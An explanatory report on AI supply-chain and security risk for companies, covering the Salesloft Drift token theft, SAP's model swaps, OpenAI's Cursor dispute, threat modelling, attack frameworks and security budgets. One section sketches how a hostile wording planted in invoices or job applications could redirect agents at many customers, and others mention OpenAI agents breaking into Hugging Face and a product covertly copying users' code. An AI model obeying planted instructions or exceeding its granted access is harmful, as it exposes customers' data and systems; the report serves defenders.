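When a salesperson asks the assistant a question, the supplier's software fetches the relevant records and sends them to a model with the question. The supplier may run that model itself or pay another company for it, which would involve a fourth company besides the customer, Salesforce and the supplier. Joule, the assistant in SAP's business software, connects to more than 70 models, according to The Straits Times' *Germany's SAP hits $14.3 billion quarterly revenue milestone, lifts 2026 view* (2026). SAP also plans to build Claude further into Joule so that agents can act in finance, human resources, procurement and supply chains. Customers that use those agents will depend on Anthropic as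 well as SAP.

Connectors link a product to other systems. Some can only read data, while others can send an email, change a record or place an order. Customers may not know everything that passes through a connector. ZCode, for example, was copying its users' code, and they did not learn of this until engineers noticed.

### The Salesloft Drift theft

Salesloft, which sells software for sales teams, owned an AI chat agent called Drift that customers could connect to Salesforce. Attackers stole the OAuth and refresh tokens for those connections. Google Threat Intelligence Group (2025) found that by 8 August 2025 the attackers were using the tokens to export large volumes of data from one company's Salesforce account after another, and that they continued until at least 18 August.

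The thieves then searched the data they had taken. Google thought they mainly wanted more credentials, according to ITPro's *Warning issued to Salesforce customers after hackers stole Salesloft Drift data*. *Salesforce pulls Drift app after OAuth exploitation by hackers* (Çelebi, 2025) reports that they obtained keys to Amazon's cloud service, tokens for the data service Snowflake, and passwords. Such secrets easily get into sales records, for example when a client types a password into a support request that stays on file. A token for a chat tool could therefore lead a thief to a company's cloud storage.

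Salesloft confirmed the breach on 19 August and revoked all connections between Drift and Salesforce the next day, according to the security company Field Effect (2025). By then the thieves had been active for at least 12 days. Salesforce later disabled every integration with Salesloft's products and removed Drift from its marketplace.

Investigators at first believed the theft affected only Salesforce connections. On 28 August Google confirmed the thieves also had tokens for Drift Email, which gave them limited access to connected Google Workspace accounts. Google told customers to treat every token for a Drift integration as compromised, according to Decipher's *UNC6395 Expands Data Theft Campaign to Email OAuth Tokens* (2025). A company that had relaxed on 20 August may have left its other Drift connections open for eight more days. Google also advised customers to replace the credentials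 of every system connected to Drift and check those systems for intruders. This would have been slow for a company that had never listed them.

Google told The Hacker News (2025) that it knew of more than 700 potentially affected organisations. CPO Magazine's *Hackers Steal OAuth Tokens via Salesloft Drift Integrations* (2025) gives "up to 700", and CyberScoop's *Hundreds of Salesforce customers impacted by attack spree* says the thieves compromised hundreds of Salesforce customers. Fewer than 700 companies may have lost data, but the number was clearly large for a theft from one supplier.

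Drift's AI model seems to have played no part in the theft. The thieves had valid tokens, so they didn't need to trick a chatbot, and the same thing could have happened with an ordinary calendar plug-in. The case matters for AI because AI products tend to request more access than plug-ins do. An assistant that answers any question about a company's customers has to be able to read all the company's data about them, while a calendar tool needs only the calendar.

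In one of the best-documented break-ins at an AI supplier in 2026, OpenAI agents got into Hugging Face's systems but opened only five customer datasets. Thieves looking for credentials would have had reason to open far more with the same access. Customers could have protected themselves only by keeping fewer secrets on Hugging Face.

### One hostile document and many customers

An attacker can also reach many of a supplier's customers without stealing anything. Agents sometimes follow instructions hidden in the material they read, and a product sold to a thousand companies often has the same model and built-in instructions at all of them. The attacker could buy one subscription, find a wording that works, and send it to the other customers in an invoice or a job application. If the wording worked one time in a hundred and agents at a thousand companies read it, about ten agents would follow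 it.

Those ten could do only what their own companies had allowed. Joule can prepare briefings for a treasury manager, and an assistant that does only that would do far less harm than one that can also place orders.

A supplier can respond to this kind of attack faster than its customers could on their own. Once one customer reports the document, the supplier can block its wording for everyone. Until it does, most customers can only switch the feature off.

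### How SAP changes the models in its products

SAP's customers cannot choose the model behind the AI features built into its products. In a January 2026 FAQ, SAP (2026) reserves the right to add, remove or replace any of these models at any time, within the terms of its cloud agreement. Customers who build their own applications on SAP's platform can choose from a list of models. They can also bring in a model from elsewhere, which gives them more control, but SAP's cloud agreement doesn't cover its use.

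SAP used this freedom in 2026. Its finance chief, Dominik Asam, told Reuters that it had replaced some of its most expensive models where cheaper ones performed well enough. SAP expects efficiency gains of more than €2 billion over two years, according to the Reuters report of 28 October, which CNA published as *SAP swaps costly AI models for cheaper alternatives*.

Cybernews described the replacements as open-weight models, but the Reuters report calls them only "lower-cost alternatives" and doesn't name them. Cybernews may well be right, since SAP (2026) says in its *Open Source Report 2025* that it builds on open models such as Mistral-3, and Asam said that SAP's own back-office work can run on open-weight software "from wherever it comes from". A customer who needs to know which model now processes its data would still have to ask.

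SAP charges customers for completed tasks, not for computing, so it can keep much of what it saves by switching to a cheaper model. Asam said SAP increasingly picks the cheapest model that can do a task to the required standard. He didn't say whether that standard includes resistance to planted instructions, which CAISI's tests of DeepSeek and GLM-5.2 showed differs greatly between models. If a customer tested an SAP feature for this resistance in September, the results might not have applied by November, because SAP could have changed the model behind the feature.

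Customers also benefit from SAP's freedom to change models. A supplier with more than 70 models can drop one that turns out to be faulty, and it could probably have kept most features running when Anthropic's models were unavailable in June. A customer that insisted on one approved model would lose some of that protection.

Some customers now care more about where a model comes from. CNA's *SAP clients increasingly worry about AI models' origin, CFO says* reports that SAP's CFO, Asam, told Reuters an American customer might not accept components developed with Chinese models. He said SAP is regularly asked whether data used by a model could "end up in places where it shouldn't end up."

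A buyer can't answer that question from a model's country of origin. Revolut's copy of GLM sends no code to Z.ai, while a European model on a badly secured server could leak everything. Origin matters more for backdoors, because one planted by the developer stays in the weights wherever they run. A buyer therefore needs to ask both who trained the model and who runs it.

### OpenAI's dispute over Cursor

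Cursor is a code editor that lets developers choose between several companies' models. The Indian Express' *The SpaceX-Cursor acquisition just cost developers access to OpenAI's models* (2026) says developers liked this neutrality and Cursor's zero-data-retention arrangements, under which companies that process users' code don't store it. In June 2026 SpaceX, which also owns Elon Musk's AI company xAI, announced a deal to buy Cursor's maker for $60 billion, and it completed the purchase in mid-August.

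On 28 August OpenAI told SpaceX that it intended to end its contract with Cursor and proposed 12 November as the last day. According to OpenAI's *Our decision on Cursor following its acquisition by SpaceX*, it had only a limited time to cancel after the change of owner and gave the longest notice the contract provided, 76 days. It said Musk's companies had broken its terms before and it could not be confident SpaceX would keep to them. OpenAI and Musk had also been fighting in court that year. Cursor would get no new models during the notice period, so it missed GPT-6 Astra, which OpenAI began releasing six days after giving notice.

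Tom's Guide's *OpenAI is leaving Cursor in November* (2026) explains that developers could keep using OpenAI's models in Cursor by connecting their own OpenAI account and paying OpenAI directly. This covered only chat and agent requests, not features such as automatic code completion, background agents or Cursor's command-line tool. Developers could also install OpenAI's own coding extension inside Cursor, or switch to Claude or another model that Cursor offered.

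Michael Truell, a co-founder of Cursor, said that OpenAI's models handled only about 5% of its users' traffic. He had reason to play down the loss, and any one customer's share could have been much higher. If a bank had approved only OpenAI's models for its code, all of its work in Cursor would have been at risk.

OpenAI did not go through with the cut-off. On 12 November it extended access without giving a new end date, according to Clubic's *OpenAI fait volte-face*. SpaceX renamed Cursor to Grok Build on 30 November, and two days later OpenAI announced an agreement that keeps its models in the product and adds the GPT-6 family, including Astra. The Standard's *OpenAI reverses plan to cut SpaceX-owned Grok Build access to its models* (2026) reports that the agreement includes stronger protections on how people may use the models and their outputs. Neither company has published the agreement's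 details, so customers can't judge how likely another dispute is.

Companies that moved their developers to another tool before 12 November spent time and money preparing for a cut-off that didn't happen, while those that did nothing kept their models but had no way of knowing they would. The sensible course was probably to test a second model or tool, as a firm worried about a ban on Chinese models should, and put off the full move until it was unavoidable.

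The change of owner may matter more to some customers than the models do. They chose a neutral start-up, but their code now passes through a product owned by a company that develops competing models. They should check whether the start-up's promises about storing code still apply.

### What contracts, questionnaires and permissions can settle

A customer can protect itself by asking the supplier questions before buying, writing protections into the contract, limiting the access it grants, and watching its own records for unusual activity.

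| Measure | What it can settle | What it leaves open |
|---|---|---|
| Contract | Notice of changes, where data may go, who pays after a breach | Whether the supplier can keep its promises; data already stolen |
| Questionnaire | Which models and subcontractors the supplier used when it answered | Later changes, and answers the customer can't check |
| Permission limits | How much a thief or a hijacked agent can reach | Misuse of the data the product needs for its work |
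| Alarms on the customer's records | How soon the customer notices a large export | Slow thefts that look like ordinary use |

A contract binds only the companies that signed it. The change-of-owner clause in the Cursor case protected OpenAI, and the developers who used Cursor had not signed that contract. Their own agreements with Cursor might have given them a refund or the right to leave early, but could not have required OpenAI to keep working with Cursor.

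A customer's influence over which models a supplier uses also depends on its bargaining power. Asam says that government agencies and companies in regulated industries increasingly set specific requirements and exclude models by origin. SAP earns enough from a defence ministry to take such a request seriously, but a firm with 40 employees will probably have to accept the standard terms.

Security questionnaires, which buyers send to suppliers, are useful when a supplier can't answer a question. A supplier that can't say which companies receive its customers' data is probably not keeping track of them. But buyers have to take most answers on trust. If a customer had asked Salesloft in July 2025 whether it stored its customers' tokens securely, Salesloft would presumably have said yes, and may have believed it.

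Permission limits do more against a theft like this one because they work even when the supplier fails. A customer that had let Drift read only the contact details it needed would have lost those details, but not its old support requests or the passwords in them. Deleting passwords from the records would have helped for the same reason. But these precautions have to be in place before the theft, and administrators are usually under pressure to grant more access, since an assistant that can read more records gives better answers.

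Alarms for large data exports could have shortened the theft, because a chat tool makes only small requests when it answers a visitor. A customer that noticed the exports on 9 August could have revoked Drift's token itself, 11 days before Salesloft did. But somebody would have had to read the alarm, and most companies have many connected products whose normal behaviour nobody has recorded.

### When a supplier must say which model it uses

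The EU's General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR) requires suppliers to disclose some of the companies behind their products. A supplier that handles personal data for a customer needs the customer's authorisation before it brings in another company to process that data. Customers often give a general authorisation in the contract. The supplier must then tell them before it adds or replaces such a company, so that they can object.

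The rule applies to companies, not models. If a supplier began sending a customer's records to Anthropic instead of OpenAI, it would have to tell the customer. If it downloaded Mistral's weights and ran them on its own servers, no new company would receive the data, and the supplier would probably not have to say which model it used. Moving from closed to open-weight models can therefore reduce the number of companies that see the data while making the change of model harder for the customer to notice.

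The EU's AI Act requires the developer of a general-purpose model to give technical documentation to companies that build the model into their products. It does not generally require those companies to tell their business customers which model they use. The Act's exemption for open-source models covers this documentation, so a supplier that switches to a smaller open-weight model may know less about it than about the closed model it replaced.

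In most other cases, a supplier has to name its model only if it has agreed to. Customers with enough bargaining power should ask for written notice of any change of model, early enough to repeat their tests. The notice should name the new model and the company that runs it. SAP does not promise such notice in its published answers about its built-in AI features, though some large customers may have negotiated it.

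## Why is a threat model harder to write and to keep current?

A customer that can't find out which AI model its supplier uses can't describe it in a threat model. Other parts of the threat model have similar gaps. Security teams could once assume that they knew their own systems, that only well-funded attackers had much skill, that many weaknesses weren't worth an attacker's time, and that somebody ran every listed control. AI has weakened all four assumptions, though not equally.

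### Assets that nobody has listed

When a company buys a server or a software licence, somebody signs for it and the security team can find the record. When an employee connects Claude to a mailbox or installs a chat interface on a rented server, the only record may be a card payment. A supplier can also add an AI feature to a product that the company approved years ago.

Pentera, which sells security testing, surveyed 300 American security chiefs, and its sponsored article in The Hacker News reports that 67% had limited visibility of AI use in their organisations and none claimed full visibility. The survey shows how unsure they are, not how much hidden AI their organisations have. A security team can roughly estimate its own hidden AI use by comparing its list of approved AI tools with network logs, sign-in records and expense claims. If the list has 12 tools and the logs show 40, the threat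 model covers less than a third of the tools in use. The true share would be smaller, because company logs miss what people do on their own phones.

When a threat model omits an asset, it also omits the attack paths through that asset. A threat model that left out a finance analyst's invoice agent might still list the payment system and the staff who have passwords to it, but not the mailbox through which strangers can influence payments.

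A threat model needs to identify the exact copy of each AI model in use, because one name can cover many copies. "GLM-5.3" might mean Z.ai's original file, a compressed version, a copy altered to remove refusals, or a hosted version behind filters. Test results for one copy may not hold for another. Two teams in the same company might run the same model, one with a correction and the other without it. A useful entry in the threat model would record the file's fingerprint, who changed the model and how, where it runs, what data and tools it can reach, and who is responsible for it.

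Tse and colleagues warn that a flaw in a widely used base model can cause failures in many applications at once. Suppose a company lists a help-desk chatbot, a coding assistant and a recruitment tool it bought as three separate assets, each with a 1% chance of failing badly each year. If the failures were independent, all three would fail in the same year about once in a million years. If all three run on the same Qwen model and a flaw in that model is the only likely cause, they would fail together about once in a hundred years. The company can't tell which estimate applies unless it knows which model each product uses.

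### Attackers with more skill than money

Security teams often sort attackers by resources, reasonably assuming that skill is expensive. Zhang describes a five-level scale from the RAND Corporation, an American research institute, that runs from amateurs to the top-priority operations of the most capable states. An attacker at the second level is one person who is proficient in security and has a few weeks, up to $10,000 and their own equipment. Each level combines skill, staff, money and time, and the scale works as long as these increase together.

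AISI measured a median cost of $168 per run for GPT-6.2 Astra on the Zero Energy network, so $10,000 would pay for 59 runs. Criminals can't simply buy those runs today, because AISI had switched off the model's safeguards and nobody was defending the network. But if an open-weight model of similar ability appears in 2027, one person with a modest budget may be able to do work that used to need a specialist team.

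There is some evidence that AI makes up for a lack of knowledge. Zhang cites a March 2026 trial by Scale AI, SecureBio, the University of Oxford and UC Berkeley, in which novices with access to several leading models answered biosecurity questions about four times as accurately as novices with only internet search. Answering questions is easier than laboratory work or hacking, so the result doesn't show that the novices had become dangerous, but it does make a person's education a worse guide to what they can find out.

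The UK government took a similar view of hacking in an open letter to business leaders in April 2026, after Anthropic announced Claude Mythos Preview. The business secretary, Liz Kendall, wrote that the most serious attacks had for years depended on a few highly skilled criminals but that this was changing, according to Computer Weekly's *UK businesses must face up to AI threat, says government*. She expected criminals to target "ordinary companies, of every size, in every sector."

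Tse and colleagues counter that misuse of the largest open-weight models is likely to come mainly from well-resourced attackers, because these models take a lot of computing power and expertise to run and retrain. This is probably right about retraining, but it is less convincing about running a model, since anyone can rent the hardware by the hour.

Attackers are also harder to identify by their tools. ITPro's *The NCSC says AI-powered cyber attacks are coming for UK firms* reports that the NCSC, the UK's cybersecurity agency, has observed Russian hackers adapting and retraining open models instead of building their own. A company that found traces of such a model on its network couldn't tell from that alone whether the attacker was a state or a teenager.

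AI developers struggle to describe attackers too. Zhang collected the safety policies of 12 developers and found that five of them, including Anthropic and Nvidia, did not describe the attacker they had in mind for hacking. Others used terms such as "low-skilled" or "well-resourced" without defining them. Magic, a small American developer, was unusually precise and specified a talented computer science undergraduate with three months and $1 million of computing. DeepSeek and MiniMax, which publish their weights, have made few disclosures of this kind.

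A company that reads a developer's test results often can't tell which attacker they apply to. Suppose a model succeeds at an attack in 5% of attempts. An attacker who tries five times has a 23% chance of succeeding at least once, and one who tries a hundred times has a chance above 99%. The developer might report either figure without saying how much time or money it assumed the attacker had.

### Paths that used to be too much trouble

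The list of attack paths is the part of a threat model that has stayed most accurate. The NCSC's annual review, which covers the year to August 2026, found that 88% of incidents at large organisations began in one of four ways: attackers exploited a public-facing application, sent phishing messages, misused a valid account, or exploited a remote-access service. In ITPro's *AI is accelerating a cybersecurity problem many organizations already had*, Tom Lovell of the IT company Infinity Group says that AI changes how quickly and cheaply attackers can search for these openings.

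Low-effort searching undermines the next step, in which the team decides which attack paths it can ignore. A team might have accepted a forgotten test server with a default password, because finding it meant trying thousands of addresses for little gain. An AI agent can try that many overnight. The NCSC's chief executive, Richard Horne, blamed the rise in attacks on weaknesses that organisations had tolerated for too long, not on new methods that AI had invented.

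On 24 November 2026 the NCSC published advice on automated attack frameworks such as ARTEX and Cairn, which began as tools for legitimate testers. Infosecurity Magazine's *NCSC Shares Guidance to Tackle Agentic Threat From ARTEX-Like Tools* reports that criminals use them at low cost, often with open models or illegally resold access to closed ones. According to the NCSC, the frameworks mostly find default or leaked passwords, badly protected interfaces between programs, and configuration mistakes. Infrawatch, a security intelligence firm, has tracked 10,848 services running such frameworks on 8,105 machines, though legitimate testers may run some of them.

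The NCSC's description fits most of the known cases, but not the attack on East Asian universities in which Cairn agents found a previously unknown flaw. Planners writing a threat model should probably expect most attacks to exploit simple weaknesses, but allow for an occasional previously unknown flaw.

Teams also have a much better measurement of what happens after an intruder gets into a network than of how the intruder gets in. Because of the setup error in Zero Energy, the models effectively started inside the network, which AISI had also cut off from the internet. Mathur reports that AISI plans to test two starting points in the next version, one outside the network and one inside.

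A closed service can mark the text and images it produces, but someone running his own copy of a model can leave the marking out, as Tse and colleagues note. A company therefore shouldn't rely on software that spots AI-written messages as one of its defences against phishing and other fraud.

### Defences that nobody runs

A threat model that makes a closed model's developer responsible for several controls becomes wrong when the company switches to a downloaded model. Tse and colleagues had the same problem with the general framework they started from, because many of its rules relied on the developer keeping control of the model after release. For open-weight models, they had to find rules that work without that control.

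The usual division of work differs between the three routes by which AI enters an organisation, and a contract can change it.

| Control | Downloaded model | Bought software | Application or agent that staff build |
|---|---|---|---|
| Access | The organisation, for its own copy only | The supplier runs the service; the customer decides which data to connect | Whoever built it, often using their own permissions |
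| Logging | The organisation, if it sets logging up | The supplier; the customer sees only activity in its own systems | The developer of a closed model logs requests; the organisation logs nothing unless the builder arranges it |
| Filtering | The organisation | The supplier, and the model's developer if the model is closed | The developer of a closed model blocks some misuse; the builder has to deal with planted instructions |
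| Patching | The organisation, for both the model and the software around it | The supplier, on its own schedule | The developer updates a closed model; the builder maintains everything else |
| Incident response | The organisation | The supplier investigates its own systems; the customer cuts off access and checks its records | The security team, if it knows the tool exists |

Downloaded models create the most work for the organisation, but it is clear who has to do it. With staff-built tools, it is easier to lose track of who is responsible. For example, an employee's agent could start sending customer records to a stranger on a Friday night, after the employee has gone home. The developer of the closed model would have a log of the requests but no reason to suspect a problem, and the security team might never have heard of the agent. Each of the five controls might work as designed without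 anybody stopping the leak.

With bought software, the difficulty is instead that incident response is split between supplier and customer. After the Salesloft Drift theft, only Salesloft could investigate how the thieves got the tokens, and only the customers could work out which passwords were in their own sales records. A threat model that assigned incident response to the supplier alone would have left out the customers' part.

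A practical remedy is to list a named person and a deputy beside each control, instead of a company or department. If nobody can think of a name, the team has found a gap.

### Frameworks that help

Several published frameworks can help a team write its threat model, though each covers only part of it. Zhang's proposal, a master's project at Tsinghua University posted in August 2026, covers attackers. He suggests describing each one by six attributes: technical sophistication, prior knowledge of the field, organisational capacity, infrastructure, money and time. AI developers would write the description before testing a model, much as medical researchers register their plans before a trial, so that they could not later choose an attacker to suit the results.

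The six attributes solve the problem with RAND's scale because a team can use them to describe someone who has little money and knowledge but considerable technical ability. They are less complete for a company than for a developer, because they leave out motive and the likelihood that such a person would attack a particular company. A developer deciding whether to publish a model can ignore both, since somebody in the world will have a motive, but a company has to decide whom to prepare for first.

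MITRE, an American non-profit, maintains ATT&CK, a catalogue of techniques that attackers have used in real incidents, and ATLAS, which extends it to attacks on AI systems. Zhang criticises both for covering only what attackers have already done. This is a serious limitation for a developer trying to foresee how people will misuse a new model, but it matters less for most companies because many incidents begin in familiar ways. But a catalogue of techniques doesn't show how many more people can now carry out each one, so a team could work through every entry and still give each the same likelihood as in 2024.

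OWASP, a non-profit best known for its lists of common flaws in web applications, publishes a similar top ten for applications built on language models. The 2025 edition begins with prompt injection and also covers data leaks, poisoned training data and agents with more power than they need. It is a good checklist for staff who build their own tools, but it does not cover attackers who use AI against ordinary servers, which is how most of the known victims of attacks using GLM-5.2 and DeepSeek were harmed.

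In March 2025 NIST, the US standards agency, published a classification of attacks on AI systems. It sorts attacks by the stage of a model's life at which they happen and by the attacker's aims, knowledge and capabilities. The knowledge and capability categories are useful for open-weight models, since an attacker who can inspect the weights has options that a customer of a closed service lacks. In December 2025 NIST also issued a preliminary draft of a cybersecurity profile for AI, which covers securing AI systems, using AI for defence, and resisting attackers who use AI. The draft is the broadest of these documents, but it sets out results to aim for and leaves each organisation to work out who might attack it.

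| Framework | What it adds | What it leaves out |
|---|---|---|
| Zhang's six attributes | An attacker's skill, money and time as separate entries | Motive, and the likelihood of an attack |
| MITRE ATT&CK and ATLAS | Techniques from real incidents | How many people can now use each technique |
| OWASP's list | Common weaknesses in AI applications | AI-run attacks on ordinary systems |
| NIST's classification and draft profile | Shared terms, and goals for both AI systems and AI-assisted attacks | Which attackers and assets matter to a given company |

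A small team doesn't need all of these frameworks. It could use OWASP's list for the tools its staff build, ATT&CK for everything else, and Zhang's attributes to rewrite its page on attackers. It would still need another way to find assets it doesn't know about.

### The NCSC's advice of December 2026

The NCSC responded to the Zero Energy result the day AISI published it, in *A major step change in AI's offensive cyber capability demands a response* (2026). Its deputy chief technology officer, Peter Haigh, argued that the progress of frontier models "changes the risk calculus for all organisations". Help Net Security reports that he advised treating any risk analysis from 2025 or earlier as likely out of date.

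He expects open models to match the Zero Energy result during 2027, so a company that reviews its analysis today has some months to act on it.

The cut-off at the end of 2025 is, if anything, too early. A company that finished its analysis in March 2026 did so before Mythos Preview completed AISI's easier network, and four months before an open-weight model did. Its list of systems would be more current than one from the previous autumn, but its account of attackers might be just as out of date.

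In Infosecurity Magazine's *UK Security Agencies Warn of Major Shift in AI’s Offensive Capabilities*, Haigh recommends that organisations take services off the internet where possible, know who owns the ones that remain, repair flaws "within hours, not days", monitor continuously, and prepare to isolate and recover systems. Organisations should also take offline any old systems that they can't scan, patch or monitor. Haigh acknowledged that these steps weren't new, but said they were newly urgent.

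Repairing flaws within hours will be the hardest of these for most companies. Even Hugging Face took up to five days to close the flaws that OpenAI's agents had used. A firm with two IT staff won't do better across all its systems. It could get closer to that speed by first putting most systems behind a login, so that only a handful need such fast repairs.

New Zealand's cybersecurity agency, the NCSC, gave similar but vaguer advice after Anthropic announced Mythos Preview. Its paper *The implications of frontier AI models for cyber defence* recommends that organisations review whether their defences are still fit for purpose and whether they can detect and contain an intruder across the network.

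### Revising one threat model

A hypothetical 200-person company makes laboratory furniture. Its 2025 threat model contains the line "Skilled intruders: out of scope, because we hold nothing they would want." Because of that line, the company accepted the risks of patching its remote-access server once a month and leaving its network unmonitored at night.

The line contains two claims: that skilled intruders are scarce, and that they therefore pick richer targets. The second claim still looks sound for states. In *The impact of AI on cyber threat* (2026), the NCSC judges that AI is unlikely to change the goals of hostile actors fundamentally but highly likely to increase their speed, scale and efficiency. A foreign intelligence service has no more use for furniture designs than before, but it may want a way into one of the company's customers. The company was safe from criminals who want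 money, however, only because skilled labour was expensive.

AISI estimated that an expert would need about 20 hours to take over its easier network, which at an assumed $100 an hour comes to about $2,000 per attempt. If one in 50 attempts against companies like the furniture company ended in a ransom, the criminal would need an average ransom of $100,000 to break even. GPT-6 Astra's median cost on the harder network was $429, which lowers the break-even ransom to $21,450 at the same success rate. If the furniture company could pay $60,000, attacking it would lose money on average at the expert's cost but make money at GPT-6 Astra's.

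The wage and the success rate are guesses. A criminal also has to negotiate the ransom and hide the money, which AI may not make much cheaper, and these extra costs would narrow the difference. But the expert's 20 hours are for the easier network, so the comparison understates what the human attacker would have to spend on the harder one.

The company can now replace its old line with a description based on Zhang's attributes, plus the motive, which he leaves out. The new attacker is one or two people who want money, know little about security, and can spend a few thousand dollars and several weeks. They run an open-weight model and a free attack framework on rented hardware. The company should assume that during 2027 they will become able to take over an unmonitored Windows network once they are inside it. It should label this a forecast, because AISI tested closed models without their safeguards,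 and real attackers would still have to get in and avoid detection.

Both accepted weaknesses now look worse. The remote-access server is one of the four usual ways attackers get in, and a month is a long time to leave a published flaw unpatched when an attacker can have an agent check for it every day. The company should put the server behind a stronger login or remove it from the internet.

Nobody was watching the Zero Energy network, so night monitoring remains untested against these models. It is still the most obvious difference between the simulated network and a well-run real one. A company that can't afford a night shift could start with a cheaper measure from the NCSC's November advice, planting false credentials where no legitimate user would look. Anyone who tries to use one sets off an alarm, and an agent may waste part of its budget on it.

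The revised document also needs a rule for when to review it. An annual review would have missed a good deal in 2026, when GLM-5.2, Kimi K3 and GLM-5.3 came out in three consecutive months. Rewriting all of it after each release would take too much time, and most releases would change only the entry on what attackers can do. The company could instead list the events that trigger a review of particular entries. If AISI or CAISI reports that an open-weight model has matched GPT-6 Astra, the team would review the entry on attackers. If a supplier changes its model or owner, the team would check who runs each control. If an employee connects an agent to the payment system, the team would add the agent to the list of assets and trace who can send it text.

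## Why is AI security hard to schedule and to budget for?

A company that has updated its threat model still needs people and money to act on it, and most companies set staffing and budgets once a year. Security leaders complain more about a lack of expertise, and about not knowing where their company uses AI, than about a lack of money. Budgeting is still hard because the cost of securing AI often falls on a department that didn't choose the AI, and often appears after managers have approved the year's budget.

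### What security leaders name as obstacles

The most specific figures come from Pentera's *AI Security & Exposure Benchmark 2026* (2026). In December 2025 a research firm working for Pentera asked 300 senior people at American companies with at least 3,000 staff to name their two biggest barriers to securing AI. Half named a lack of internal expertise, 48% a lack of visibility into AI use, 36% a lack of dedicated tools, and 30% unclear testing methods. Only 17% named a limited budget.

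Respondents who were short of skills, visibility and money could name only two of the three, so more than 17% may have been short of money. A company can also lack experts because it can't afford them. Pentera calls its respondents chief information security officers (CISOs), but its own breakdown shows that only 19% held that title. Another 29% were chief information officers, who often set the security team's budget and may be less likely to say it is too small.

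Some of the answers are also hard to reconcile. Three-quarters of respondents said they protected AI with their existing security tools and a third said they had no technical controls for it, so at least 8% said both. Pentera sells security testing, so it stands to gain from its advice to invest in skills and testing before new tools. Still, the gap between 50% and 17% is wide enough that money was probably not the main problem for most of these large companies.

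In a 2026 survey of about 300 security leaders by the consultancy BCG, more than 80% were continuing to increase their budgets into 2027, but only 41% had a formal policy on governing AI, and 23% monitored or logged their AI agents. Fewer than 20% had adopted tools to watch for shadow AI or detect planted instructions. Delay may explain some of the gap between budgets and controls, since a company that raises its budget this year may not have the new controls running until next year.

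Neither survey separates open-weight models or in-house AI from AI in general. The nearest evidence comes from IBM, a technology company that publishes a yearly study of data breaches by the research firm Ponemon Institute. IBM's *AI‑powered adversaries and the enterprise risk challenge* (2026) reports similar rates of security incidents on open-source AI and on AI from outside vendors. It concludes that how a company manages its AI matters more than whether it builds or buys it. All the companies had suffered a breach, and the article doesn't give either rate, so this is weak support for treating open-source and vendor AI as equally risky.

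### Whether money is the obstacle

Survey estimates of security budget growth vary widely. For the *2025 Security Budget Benchmark Summary Report* (2025), the research company IANS and the recruiter Artico Search asked CISOs about the budgets they had received. Pentera asked about plans for the coming year, as did the security software company Exabeam, whose survey appears in TechIntelPro's *Exabeam Report* (2026).

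| Survey | Respondents | Finding |
|---|---|---|
| IANS and Artico Search, April to August 2025 | 587 CISOs | Average budget rose 4%, compared with 8% in 2024 |
| BCG, 2026 | About 300 security leaders | Spending rose 12% in 2025, when 7% was expected |
| Pentera, December 2025 | 300 senior IT and security staff | 66% expected an increase in 2026, 23% one above 10% |
| Exabeam, published February 2026 | 750 IT decision-makers | 95% planned an increase in 2026, 74% one of 10% or more |

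Planned security budgets seem to exceed actual ones. In the IANS study, only 47% of CISOs received a budget increase in 2025, down from 62% a year earlier (Alger, 2025, *Average Cyber Budget Reaches 5 Year Low, CISOs Discuss*). Exabeam and Pentera asked about the same year and got very different answers, so neither result is a safe forecast.

The IANS and BCG figures could both be right if companies approve modest budgets and then find extra money when something happens. BCG's figures offer some support for this, since spending grew five percentage points faster than expected. But the surveys may have reached different kinds of company.

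A lack of money limits some security teams. According to BetaNews' *Cybersecurity budget growth hits a five-year low*, most CISOs were not getting budget increases in line with their growing responsibilities. IANS's *Large Enterprise CISOs Face Budget and Expectations Disconnect* (2026) found the same pattern among 355 CISOs at companies with more than $1 billion in revenue, whose budgets were growing, but more slowly.

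Growth in security staffing also slowed, from 12% in 2024 to 7% in 2025, according to ASIS International. In Pentera's survey, 64% of respondents expected AI to raise security spending without adding staff, even though half lacked expertise. Companies can spend that money on training or consultants, but if they buy tools, they still need someone who understands the output.

Industry averages are little help to a CISO asking for a larger budget. Help Net Security's *CISOs grapple with AI demands within flat budgets* reports a benchmark from RH-ISAC, an information-sharing group for retailers and hospitality companies, in which security spending averaged 0.75% of revenue and 5.8% of the IT budget. IT spending averaged 3.9% of revenue, so security's 0.75% would be about 19% of an average IT budget, not 5.8%. The averages presumably cover different sets of companies. A CISO could use the same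 report to justify two budgets, one about three times as large as the other.

### Who pays when a company hosts its own model

A company that replaces a closed model with one it runs itself usually pays less for the model, as Revolut did, but has to take over monitoring, filtering, patching and testing. Often, the department that saves the money does not do this work.

Suppose a company budgets $300 a month for each of 500 engineers to use a closed coding model, or $1.8 million a year. If hosting an open-weight model costs half as much, the engineering department saves $900,000 a year. The security team then needs two specialists at an assumed $175,000 a year each, plus $150,000 a year for logging, filtering and testing. The company still saves $400,000 a year overall.

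The security team is $500,000 worse off unless somebody moves money into its budget. Respondents to Pentera's survey spent an average of $2.48 million a year on security, not counting salaries. A 4% increase would be about $99,000, which wouldn't cover the tools, let alone the specialists. Engineering would report a large saving while security reported a large overrun, and a finance director who saw only security's report might refuse to pay for the monitoring.

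Testing costs also depend on decisions that the security team doesn't make, such as when to switch models. Pentera's respondents spent about $300,000 a year on penetration testing. If testing one model in its working environment cost $40,000, a company that switched models four times in a year would spend $160,000, more than half that amount. Revolut's engineers used four models in 2026.

In Pentera's survey, 56% of companies shared responsibility for AI security among several teams, and 20% gave it to the security team alone. Only 1% had a separate budget line for it, while 78% paid for it from a broader security budget. The remaining 21% expected to add a budget within a year. Pentera presents that 21% as a sign that AI security is maturing, though those companies had set nothing aside for it at the time of the survey.

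CDW's *Who Should Pay for AI Security?* (2026) discusses whether the security budget or the AI project that creates the risk should fund new controls. CDW, which sells IT services, argues that the CISO should lead because existing controls can deal with many AI risks, but that a company must first settle who is responsible for what.

Charging each project for its own security lets managers see the full cost before they choose a model, but it also gives staff a reason to hide projects from the security team. A sensible compromise would be to charge each project for the work its own model requires, such as testing, and to pay for shared controls centrally.

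### What shadow AI adds to the cost of a breach

Companies also lose money through AI that nobody budgeted to protect. *Ten Takeaways from IBM's 2026 Cost of a Data Breach Report* (2026), by the American law firm Baker Donelson, reports that 43% of the organisations in IBM's study had a security incident involving shadow AI, up from 20% a year earlier. Breaches involving shadow AI cost an average of $5.39 million, up from $4.63 million.

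The $4.99 million average for all breaches includes those involving shadow AI. If those were 43% of the total, the others averaged about $4.69 million, which is $700,000 less than the average for breaches involving shadow AI. IBM's *2025 Cost of a Data Breach Report* used a different measure and found that a high level of shadow AI added $670,000 to the cost of the average breach.

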